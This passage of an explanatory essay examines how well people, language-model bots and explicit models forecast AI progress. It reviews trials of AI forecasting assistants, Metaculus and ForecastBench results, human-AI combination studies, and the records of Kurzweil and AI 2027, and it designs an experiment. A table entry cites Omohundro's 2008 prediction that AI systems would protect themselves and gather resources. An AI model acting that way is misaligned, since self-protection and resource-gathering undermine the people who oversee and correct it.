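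But only six people rated the importance of combined methods. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.83, which gives the average a standard error of 0.83 ÷ √6, or about 0.34. Combined methods led the next method, which scored 4.29, by less than that standard error. The scores also measure what experts considered worth pursuing, not whether anyone's forecasts became more accurate. The same group gave its highest rating of all, 4.62, to the question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress.

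## Language-model assistants for human forecasters

An expert can also get help from a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can look up facts, suggest base rates (how often similar things have happened before), estimate a probability and respond to objections. In July 2026, for his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked an assistant made by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The assistant gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%.

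The explanation from FutureSearch's system listed several things that would all have to go right, including treatments for more than 200 viruses and wide public use of them. This resembles decomposition, but it gave no probability for each step and no rule for combining them, so a user who thinks wide use is twice as likely can't enter that and see how the 7% changes. The user can tell the assistant this and get a new number, but the number might have changed anyway, because these systems choose their words partly at random. The explanation also described the goal as very ambitious "without transformative AI acceleration", but gave no figure for how likely such AI was by 2040 or how much of the 7% depended on it. In an explicit forecasting model, the probability of such AI would be an input anyone could change.

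The advantage of an assistant is that forecasters can use it on questions for which nobody has built a model, and it can draw on news that models of AI progress leave out.

### A good adviser and a bad one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran an early randomised test, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. They recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and analysed the forecasts of the 991 who passed an attention check and used the assistant they were given. Everyone forecast six numbers for the end of December: an index of transport shares, migrants reaching Europe by sea, the Bitcoin network's computing rate, commercial flights in operation, new AI papers on a preprint site, and the dollar's price in roubles.

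The experimenters randomly gave each person one of three assistants. The first ran on GPT-4 Turbo, released two weeks earlier, with instructions to forecast as superforecasters do, by starting from base rates, breaking hard problems into parts and stating uncertainty. The second ran on the same model, with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The third, given to the control group, was an older, weaker system instructed not to give forecasts. The table shows the average errors, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

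| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Good practice | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately biased | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Weak control | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Across all six questions, the first assistant reduced users' errors by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the experimenters asked the two assistants for forecasts directly, the biased one was further off every time. It overestimated the sea arrivals by 471% and the number of AI papers by 322%, while the first assistant overestimated the arrivals by 20% and underestimated the papers by 55%. The biased assistant's users therefore can't have improved just by copying good numbers. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing figures and uncertainty made people think harder.

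The Bitcoin question accounts for part of this. Many participants seem to have confused the network's computing rate with the price of a bitcoin, and the biased assistant's users gave far higher answers, which happened to be closer to the correct figure. Without that question, the gains were 41% with the good-practice assistant and 29% with the biased one. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, though their reason is plausible.

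Even so, the biased assistant helped, perhaps because it gave people the right order of magnitude, which is a simpler explanation than deeper thought. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, and a guess can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The assistant's figure was 46% too high, but its users' error on that question was 0.03, compared with 0.39 for the control group. On the dollar's price in roubles, a small number that anyone can look up, its users did worse than the control group. But they did better on the share index, which is just as easy to look up, so the pattern is not consistent.

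If this explanation is right, AI experts should gain less, because they already know roughly how large most of the relevant quantities are. Schoenegger and colleagues found no sign that skilled forecasters gained less than others, but they measured skill with only three short questions. Their control assistant was both weaker and barred from forecasting, so the experiment doesn't isolate what caused the gain, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes. The experiment also didn't test whether people with an assistant forecast better than the assistant alone, though this mattered little in 2023 because AI forecast poorly then.

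### The standings in 2026

Since 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus has regularly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that guide a language model through research and forecasting. For a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means that the bots and the professionals tied. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which is like giving a 49% chance to an event that happened and that the professionals had put at 60%. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bots had reached −1.25 by early 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest figure as −0.26, which is like the bots giving 59.8% to the professionals' 60%. A gap that small could easily be due to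 chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament. Preseen's bot came third this spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup unfinished, bots held first place and five of the top ten. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. Simpler bots do less well. One that Metaculus ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup. Only 54 entrants answered most of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

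A separate test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically level with them by July. But the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round for this autumn, which Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* would only "reset the clock" on the flaw. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, adds that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but concedes that its sample is small.

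### What a person adds to a better forecaster

Suppose an event's true chance is q. A forecast of p then has an expected Brier score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If an AI forecasts an 80% chance and a person lowers it to 60%, the change improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is below 70%. If events the AI rates at 80% happen 80% of the time, lowering all of those forecasts to 60% worsens the average Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20. To improve on the AI, the person has to pick out the cases where it is wrong, which gets harder as the AI gets better.

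*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small trial that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In it, 77 students and other adults in Berkeley forecast questions from Polymarket, a betting market, and some of them could use one of four AI systems. The last row of the table is the average of the three rows above it, weighted by the number of people in each.

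| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 0.147 |
| AI alone (average of the four systems) | – | 0.055 |
| With AI, mostly adopting its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| With AI, checking an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| With AI, reasoning back and forth | 9 | 0.038 |
| Everyone with AI | 42 | 0.136 |

Access to AI barely improved the average forecast, which remained more than twice as bad as the AI's. The nine people who used the AI to check an earlier guess would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25 (lower is better). Ming reports that they used the AI to support their reasoning rather than challenge it. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the AI beat all four AI systems and came close to the market's score of 0.035. They tended to consider what events might intervene or what the market could be missing, and relied on the AI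 for data.

It would be rash to tell forecasters to work as those nine did, because the same style might not make other people as accurate. Ming sorted people into styles only after seeing how they had worked, and the successful ones also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. In a side test, 30 other participants used an assistant that withheld answers and asked questions. The share who reasoned back and forth with it rose from 21% to 30%, but those who would otherwise have copied answers did no better than people working alone, and nearly everyone disliked the assistant.

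Other comparisons have also found little benefit from adding people. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 346 managers, three investors and a range of AI systems to predict which of 30 technology ventures would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best AI put about 79% of pairs in the right order and the best person about 60%. Combining human and AI forecasts did not beat the best AI, though this is a demanding standard because nobody knew beforehand which AI would be best. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on 952 questions of other kinds, the best human-AI combinations were only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than AI alone.

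Combining human and AI forecasts helps when they make different mistakes. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), combining an AI system's forecasts with a market's produced more accurate forecasts than the market alone. The method of combining them also matters. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), older AI systems became 17% to 28% more accurate when researchers showed them the median human forecast, but averaging the human and AI forecasts was more accurate still.

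People may improve some kinds of forecast more than others. In a retail experiment described in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), AI alone did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while people improved accuracy over long periods in stable conditions. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive cover long periods, but conditions are far from stable, so the result doesn't show whether people would improve them.

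Schoenegger and colleagues thought the benefit of combining people and AI would probably grow as AI's own forecasts improved, but they said it might also be temporary. They compared it to chess, where they said a person could improve a program's play from about 1994 to 2004, before the programs became too strong.

### Asking an assistant about AI

Forecasts of AI progress may be an exception to the good results. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This summer, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, during 2026, but it has since solved one.

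Nearly all the tests described here used questions that resolved within months, and some of AI's advantage on those comes from reading faster than people can. De Neufville describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Fast reading will probably help less in forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, because no document contains that date.

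A language-model assistant researching when advanced AI will arrive will find other people's forecasts. In the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from prediction markets and computing-based models fall in the 2030s, and the central estimate from the best-known survey is 2047. An assistant that reads these and answers "the late 2030s" has added no evidence. If an expert has already read the same forecasts and treats the assistant's answer as a second opinion, the expert counts those forecasts twice.

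Many AI timelines are also conditional, such as those that assume nobody slows development. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expect it to improve gradually.

Forecasters can find it hard to know when to reject an assistant's answer. Alexander asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. He had hoped for a higher probability and decided that such systems do not answer this kind of question well. He also admitted that he was rejecting their advice the first time it really challenged his views. With an explicit model, he could have looked for the input he disagreed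 with.

An expert can recover some of that by asking the assistant to build a forecasting model instead of naming a date. The assistant can write the program, collect data for the inputs and run the simulation, and the expert can then read the code and change the numbers. Someone still has to check the work, as the bug in the AI 2027 model showed. Some AI forecasters already do part of this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the top system on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information on each and combines forecasts from several language models.

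Alexander describes a larger version that would forecast every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches, far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has studied how accurate it is.

### Many experts, one assistant

If ten experts are each typically six years off and their errors are unrelated, the average of their dates is typically off by only 1.9 years. If consulting the same assistant gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 4.4 years, and asking a hundred experts instead of ten would reduce that only to 4.3. But the experts would agree more closely, which would look like stronger evidence to anyone who surveyed them.

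Something like this may have happened in the 2023 experiment. Without the Bitcoin question, people with the biased assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, but the error of their median forecast was nearly twice as large (0.28 against 0.15). A bias that everyone shares shifts the median, whereas wild guesses on both sides barely change it. With the Bitcoin question included, the order reversed, so Schoenegger and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about groups.

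Separate bots can also share errors. Metaculus asked bot makers in the spring tournament which AI systems they used. The ten highest-placed who replied all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine used the same version. Adding bots to a team stopped helping at around ten. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12, though weak bots probably explain much of that.

The same risk affects Delphi panels, whose members revise their answers after seeing a summary of the whole group's answers. A language model can write the summaries, research points for the panellists or take part as a panellist. If it writes the summary, any mistake reaches the whole panel. In studies covered in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, discussion among AI systems made their forecasts more accurate when the group mixed different systems, but not when all were the same. Giving each system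 different evidence also prevented herding. To limit the risk in a similar way, a panel on AI timelines could collect every expert's first answer before anyone consults an assistant, then give the experts different assistants for the second round.

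## Whether people who used models forecast AI better

The bots' results come mostly from questions about topics such as elections and markets. For forecasts of AI itself, Brundage claimed in 2015 that predictions generally turn out better when they come from a model than from intuition, which would strongly support Muehlhauser's suggestion. His one source was *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014). (This is the Stuart Armstrong who compared 95 dates for human-level AI, not the J. Scott Armstrong of the postcards experiment.) The three conclude that models beat expert intuition, and they present this as a lesson of five case studies.

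### Five famous predictions

| Prediction | Basis, as Armstrong and colleagues classify it | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955: ten researchers could make a significant advance towards AI in one summer | Expert judgement, comparison with similar cases | Very wrong |
| Hubert Dreyfus, 1965: the optimism of AI researchers would fade | Comparison with similar cases, non-expert judgement, philosophy | Mostly right, but pushed too far |
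| John Searle, 1980: a program that manipulates symbols understands nothing | Philosophy, expert judgement | Of three testable predictions drawn from it, two right and one too early to judge |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999: what computers would do by 2009 | Models, expert judgement, philosophy | 42% correct |
| Steve Omohundro, 2008: AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources | Philosophy, expert judgement | Could happen; not shown to be likely |

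Only Kurzweil used a forecasting model, so his record is the only evidence from the five cases on how well such models do. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he extended exponential trends in computing and judged how the resulting machines would enter daily life. Armstrong and colleagues split his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". In the remaining 11%, they could not classify the statement.

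We can't compare Kurzweil's 42% with anyone else's score, because nobody else had answered the same 172 questions in 1999. An engineer with no model might have got 20% or 50%. Armstrong and colleagues find 42% impressive because many of the statements were quite specific, and they may be right. But the score depends on both Kurzweil's trends and his judgement about how people would use the technology, and the volunteers' marks don't separate the two.

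Armstrong and colleagues base their argument that Kurzweil's model deserves more trust than his judgement on a different comparison, between the volunteers' grades and reviews that Kurzweil commissioned of his own predictions. Those reviews had found 102 of 108 predictions correct, and 127 of 147. Because the volunteers were so much harsher, Armstrong and colleagues infer that he learns little from feedback and that readers should attend to his model. But a forecaster who grades his old predictions generously may still make good ones. They also rejected his grander model, a law tying the growth of computing to the evolution of life, as almost certainly mistaken, so even in this case someone had to judge which of his models to believe.

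The other cases provide little evidence about models. The Dartmouth organisers were wrong despite being leading experts, while Dreyfus, an outsider to AI, was right. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on expertise. Armstrong and colleagues describe the Dartmouth plan as well decomposed, so the case is, if anything, slight evidence against the idea that breaking a problem into parts protects forecasters from overconfidence.

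Most of the support for using models comes from outside AI, in particular from the review by Grove and colleagues. That review covers health and behaviour, where there are known outcomes to learn from.

Armstrong and colleagues also report that AI arrival dates from "experts" had a standard deviation of 26 years and those from "non-experts" 27, leaving out dates after 2100. Because of the labelling error that Grace found, this in effect compares unexplained intuition with a mixed group that included reasoned forecasts. The similar spread gives no sign that showing their reasoning brought people's dates closer together, though it doesn't measure accuracy.

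Brundage's claim that this is "generally" true therefore rests on one man's predictions about computers and on research into other subjects. A better test would compare many forecasters' answers to the same questions, and records of such answers now exist.

### The tournament of 2022

Hadshar ran answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament through Cotra's model. In that tournament, experts and superforecasters forecast four AI results that are now known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

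| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the olympiad, the experts' Brier score is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95. Answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

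The three test scores need a gentler reading. A test can produce many different scores, so these percentages are presumably the chance that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give 10% or less to that about a tenth of the time, and would average 50% over many tests. The experts averaged 30% on these three. If the tests were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 30% or lower about one time in eight, which is hardly damning. The superforecasters' average of 12% would come up less than one time in a hundred. (Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so both results are somewhat less surprising than that.)

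The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved. Some of these questions concerned climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air that year, the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60, but the actual figure was 0.01. In these AI and climate examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them look better on AI and worse on climate.

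The institute also scored two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

This is the closest the tournament comes to comparing judgement with a model, and the model did well. The result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have done very badly on the AI tests, so the good overall score of that assumption must come from other subjects. Also, no one tested forecasters who could see the trend rule.

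### Panels that were overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Several of the panel's forecasts have become outdated very quickly.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median forecast was too low, but the section has only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, the leading systems had solved only one problem each, but between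 them they had solved three.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast what METR's time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

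A panellist could have extended the trend carefully and still have forecast far too low, so the low forecasts are not evidence that the panellists ignored it. When the survey opened, 255 days were left in the year. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate, 1.5 hours grows to 1.5 × 2^(255/213), or 3.4 hours, which is exactly the experts' median. With a doubling time of 89 days, METR's January estimate for the period since 2024, it grows to 11 hours. (Both doubling times are for 50% success, so these results are approximate.)

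Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with actual scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest error was 20 percentage points, on a test of hacking skills called Cybench. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI guesses that one cause was that people had not extended the trend. This is weak evidence that a model would have helped, since Epoch AI interpreted the explanations after the result was known.

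### One forecaster's trends

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts this October, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

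Benjamin Todd, an AI writer on the panel, explains how he reached his forecasts. In March 2025 he informally extrapolated existing trends to the end of 2026. He judges about three of those forecasts to be on track and says three or four predicted progress that was too slow. On the panel that August, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most panellists gave lower forecasts, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

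He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also been thinking about test scores on the wrong scale. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath shows how much such choices matter. Because a score can't exceed 100%, a common way to project scores is to assume that the odds of solving a problem (the share solved divided by the share unsolved) grow by a constant factor each year. In late 2024 the best score was 2%, or 24% counting o3, a system that OpenAI had just announced. A year later it was 40.7%. Projecting the growth from 2% to 40.7% forward another nine months gives 91%, close to the actual 94%. Starting from 24% instead gives 55%. The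 two projections differ only in the starting score, which neither the formula nor the data source determines.

Todd reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. He had been using trends all along, but he changed his judgement about which trend to extend and how.

Trends did little to help anyone forecast AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was much more hopeful, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. None of the AI timeline models described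 so far forecasts when this would happen. Todd had a trend in test scores, but he overestimated the gap between hard problems with known answers and unsolved problems.

### The record of the people who build models

The *AI 2027* story of April 2025 is the most detailed near-term forecast from people who also build computational models. Todd reports its authors' estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. At that pace, the world would be two to five months behind the story after 18 months, which is a better result than nearly all the forecasters Todd scored achieved. The story underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

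An independent assessment would be better than a self-assessment. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found over 85% of his predictions correct, while independent volunteers found 42% correct. The self-assessment of *AI 2027* at least found that its forecast was too fast.

Their model may not deserve much credit. The accompanying calculation, with its bug and unnoticed assumption, didn't produce the story's revenue figures or month-by-month events. If the story was good and the calculation was faulty, the authors' skill must have come largely from elsewhere, perhaps from following AI research closely or from working inside a leading company, as Kokotajlo had at OpenAI.

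Epoch AI's Direct Approach model assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow by 34% to 91% a year and that algorithms would improve by 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the tournament's superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% and algorithms to improve by 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude, while its experts expected 6% to 20% for spending and 0.15 to 0.23 for algorithms. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, which is within Epoch AI's range and above both groups' ranges. But Epoch AI released its model seven months after the tournament ended, and its main work is collecting such data. Building a model may have helped simply by giving someone a reason to look up the numbers.

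Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg based their forecasts of human-level AI on the brain's computing power. If it arrives in 2029, Kurzweil and Legg will have been about right from nearly thirty years away. They will also have done better than the usual forecast, since more than a third of the 95 dates that Armstrong collected were 15 to 25 years ahead, which from 2000 means 2015 to 2025. But Moravec used much the same method, and his two dates, 2010 and 2040, would have been 19 years early and 11 years late. Those dates are 30 years apart, about as long as the whole wait that Kurzweil and Legg predicted.

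### Why none of this isolates the models

No published study seems to have compared the scores of AI forecasters who used a model with the scores of those who didn't. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words that panellists wrote to explain their forecasts, and a researcher could begin such a study by marking which explanations used an explicit calculation. The result would be useful, but it wouldn't separate the effect of using a model from other differences between people who build models and people who don't.

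People mostly build models of AI timelines because they already suspect that AI is moving fast. Lifland, for example, thought a more careful model would have left his view of 2027 much the same. When AI advances faster than expected, such people will forecast well with or without a model. The company leaders in Todd's review also forecast well, and Todd does not credit them with using a model. They had inside information and a commercial interest in optimism, and optimistic forecasts happened to do well.

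The experts' record in the 2022 tournament is an example of this confounding. If the institute had scored only the AI questions, the experts would have seemed better forecasters than the superforecasters. The climate questions suggest that part of their advantage was just a habit of expecting progress. Nobody has asked the builders of AI timeline models to forecast hydrogen prices, so we can't tell how much of the builders' record comes from the same habit.

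The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated, because the same growth in computing power and the same training methods drive scores in mathematics, programming and reading, as well as AI companies' revenue. A forecaster who was right about all of them in 2025 may have correctly predicted only one underlying trend. Meng and colleagues had the same problem with energy costs, where a single surprise common to all six comparisons could have decided the results.

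People may also remember the models that came close and forget the rest. Suppose that in 2000 twenty people had each published a model, and that their dates were scattered at random between 2010 and 2060. For any true date in that period, except at the very edges, the chance that at least one model would come within two years of it is 1 − (46/51)²⁰, or 87%. Thirty years later, people would be quoting that model. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates were not random guesses, but somebody looking back from 2026 can't easily tell how many rival models have been forgotten.

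Even the arrival of human-level AI might not settle who was right. The panel's definition of AGI, for example, requires that it cost no more than five times as much as a person. If an AI can do all the required work in 2029 but costs ten times as much as a person, a forecaster with a looser definition will claim success, while the panel's question will stay open. The panel also asks in what year most panellists will agree that AGI exists, so its members have to forecast opinion as well as technology.

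A similar question on the panel has already caused confusion. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that panellists estimated what share of the panel in 2030 would call progress "rapid", but the report's text treated their answers as the chance of rapid progress. A panellist who thinks rapid progress is very unlikely, but expects a fifth of the panel to call almost anything rapid, should answer 20%. It would be a mistake to score that answer as a probability of rapid progress, whatever model produced it.

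### The experiment nobody has run

Random assignment would deal with the worst of these problems. A researcher could ask several hundred experts for probabilities on 40 questions about AI that will resolve within one or two years, then give a random half of the experts a forecasting model whose inputs they can change. The other half would get the same data and time to think, but no model. Everyone would then forecast again. The researcher would have to freeze the model's code and default inputs beforehand, so that nobody could improve them after seeing results.

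This gives all four of the forecasts that need comparing:

- the experts without the model: the second answers of the half who never saw it
- the model alone: its output with the default inputs
- a plain average: the model's output averaged with the first answers of the half who later used it
- the experts with the model: the second answers of that half

If the experts with the model forecast better than those without it but worse than the average, the model contains useful information and the experts are using it badly.

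The study would need to be large. Suppose forecasters' average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.02. That difference is small but worth having, about the same as raising a forecast from 60% to 63% for an event that then happens. The usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 250

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many people.

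The institute's panel has about 390 experts and superforecasters, somewhat fewer than the 500 experts needed. If all of them took part, the study could detect a difference of 0.023. Adjusting for people's scores on their first answers would reduce the number needed. If those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with scores on the second answers, the number is multiplied by 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. The study would then need about 160 people per group, or 320 in total, which the panel has.

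More people can't make up for questions that share one cause. If the outcomes of *n* questions have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about overall progress as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about three, and 400 questions would raise it to 3.3. The experiment could therefore show convincingly that a model helped in, say, 2027 and 2028, and leave open whether it would have helped in slower years.

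The researcher could reduce this problem by asking forecasters which of two tests will show the larger gain, since the answer depends less on how fast AI is moving overall. The researcher could also split the model users into two groups and give one a model that extends the recent fast trend and the other a model that extends the old slow one. If only the fast model improves forecasts, the likely reason is that it gave higher numbers in a fast year. If both do, that is some evidence that having a model helps. This design would require a third group of the same size.

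The questions must also resolve on time. Of 111 questions on AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, 69 had clear answers by June 2023, as Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. A study that needs 40 resolved questions should perhaps begin with 60.

### From next year's tests to human-level AI

If a model helped in the experiment, that would show only that it improved forecasts a year or two ahead, and the dates people care about may be decades away. The 2022 tournament offers some evidence on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasts, because its participants also forecast the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views of those risks.

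Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about 2100, so a person could not find the right view by following the accurate ones. Short-run skill may still be useful over longer periods, and with only 38 resolved questions, luck may have hidden real differences in skill. A forecast of catastrophe also involves much more than a date for advanced AI.

A near-term result can still change a long-range forecast if the same belief underlies the forecasts of both. In the tournament, the experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 would have averaged these to 5%. The olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters' (8.6% against 2.3%), so that person should raise their trust in the experts from 50% to 79% and their AGI forecast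 to about 7%. But this assumes that whoever is right about mathematics is also right about AGI. People who think AGI depends mainly on dealing with unfamiliar situations, or on AI becoming cheap, have no reason to accept that assumption and would stay at 5%.

The panel's long-range views have moved little. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity ranks at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, over nine months in which AI overtook several of the panel's forecasts. The panelists may have been slow to learn, and they may also have thought that programming tests are a poor guide to the economy. Todd agrees that they have been right about the economy so far, since most of them expected no large effect on output or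 employment by now and there hasn't been one.

Alexander describes the same gap for AI systems that make forecasts, which do well on ordinary questions, but researchers still have to learn how that success declines on other kinds. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments that would keep scoring short-term accuracy while testing new methods for long-term questions. The 2022 tournament has more questions due to resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom. These will provide the first scores for eight-year forecasts by people whose three-year accuracy is already known.
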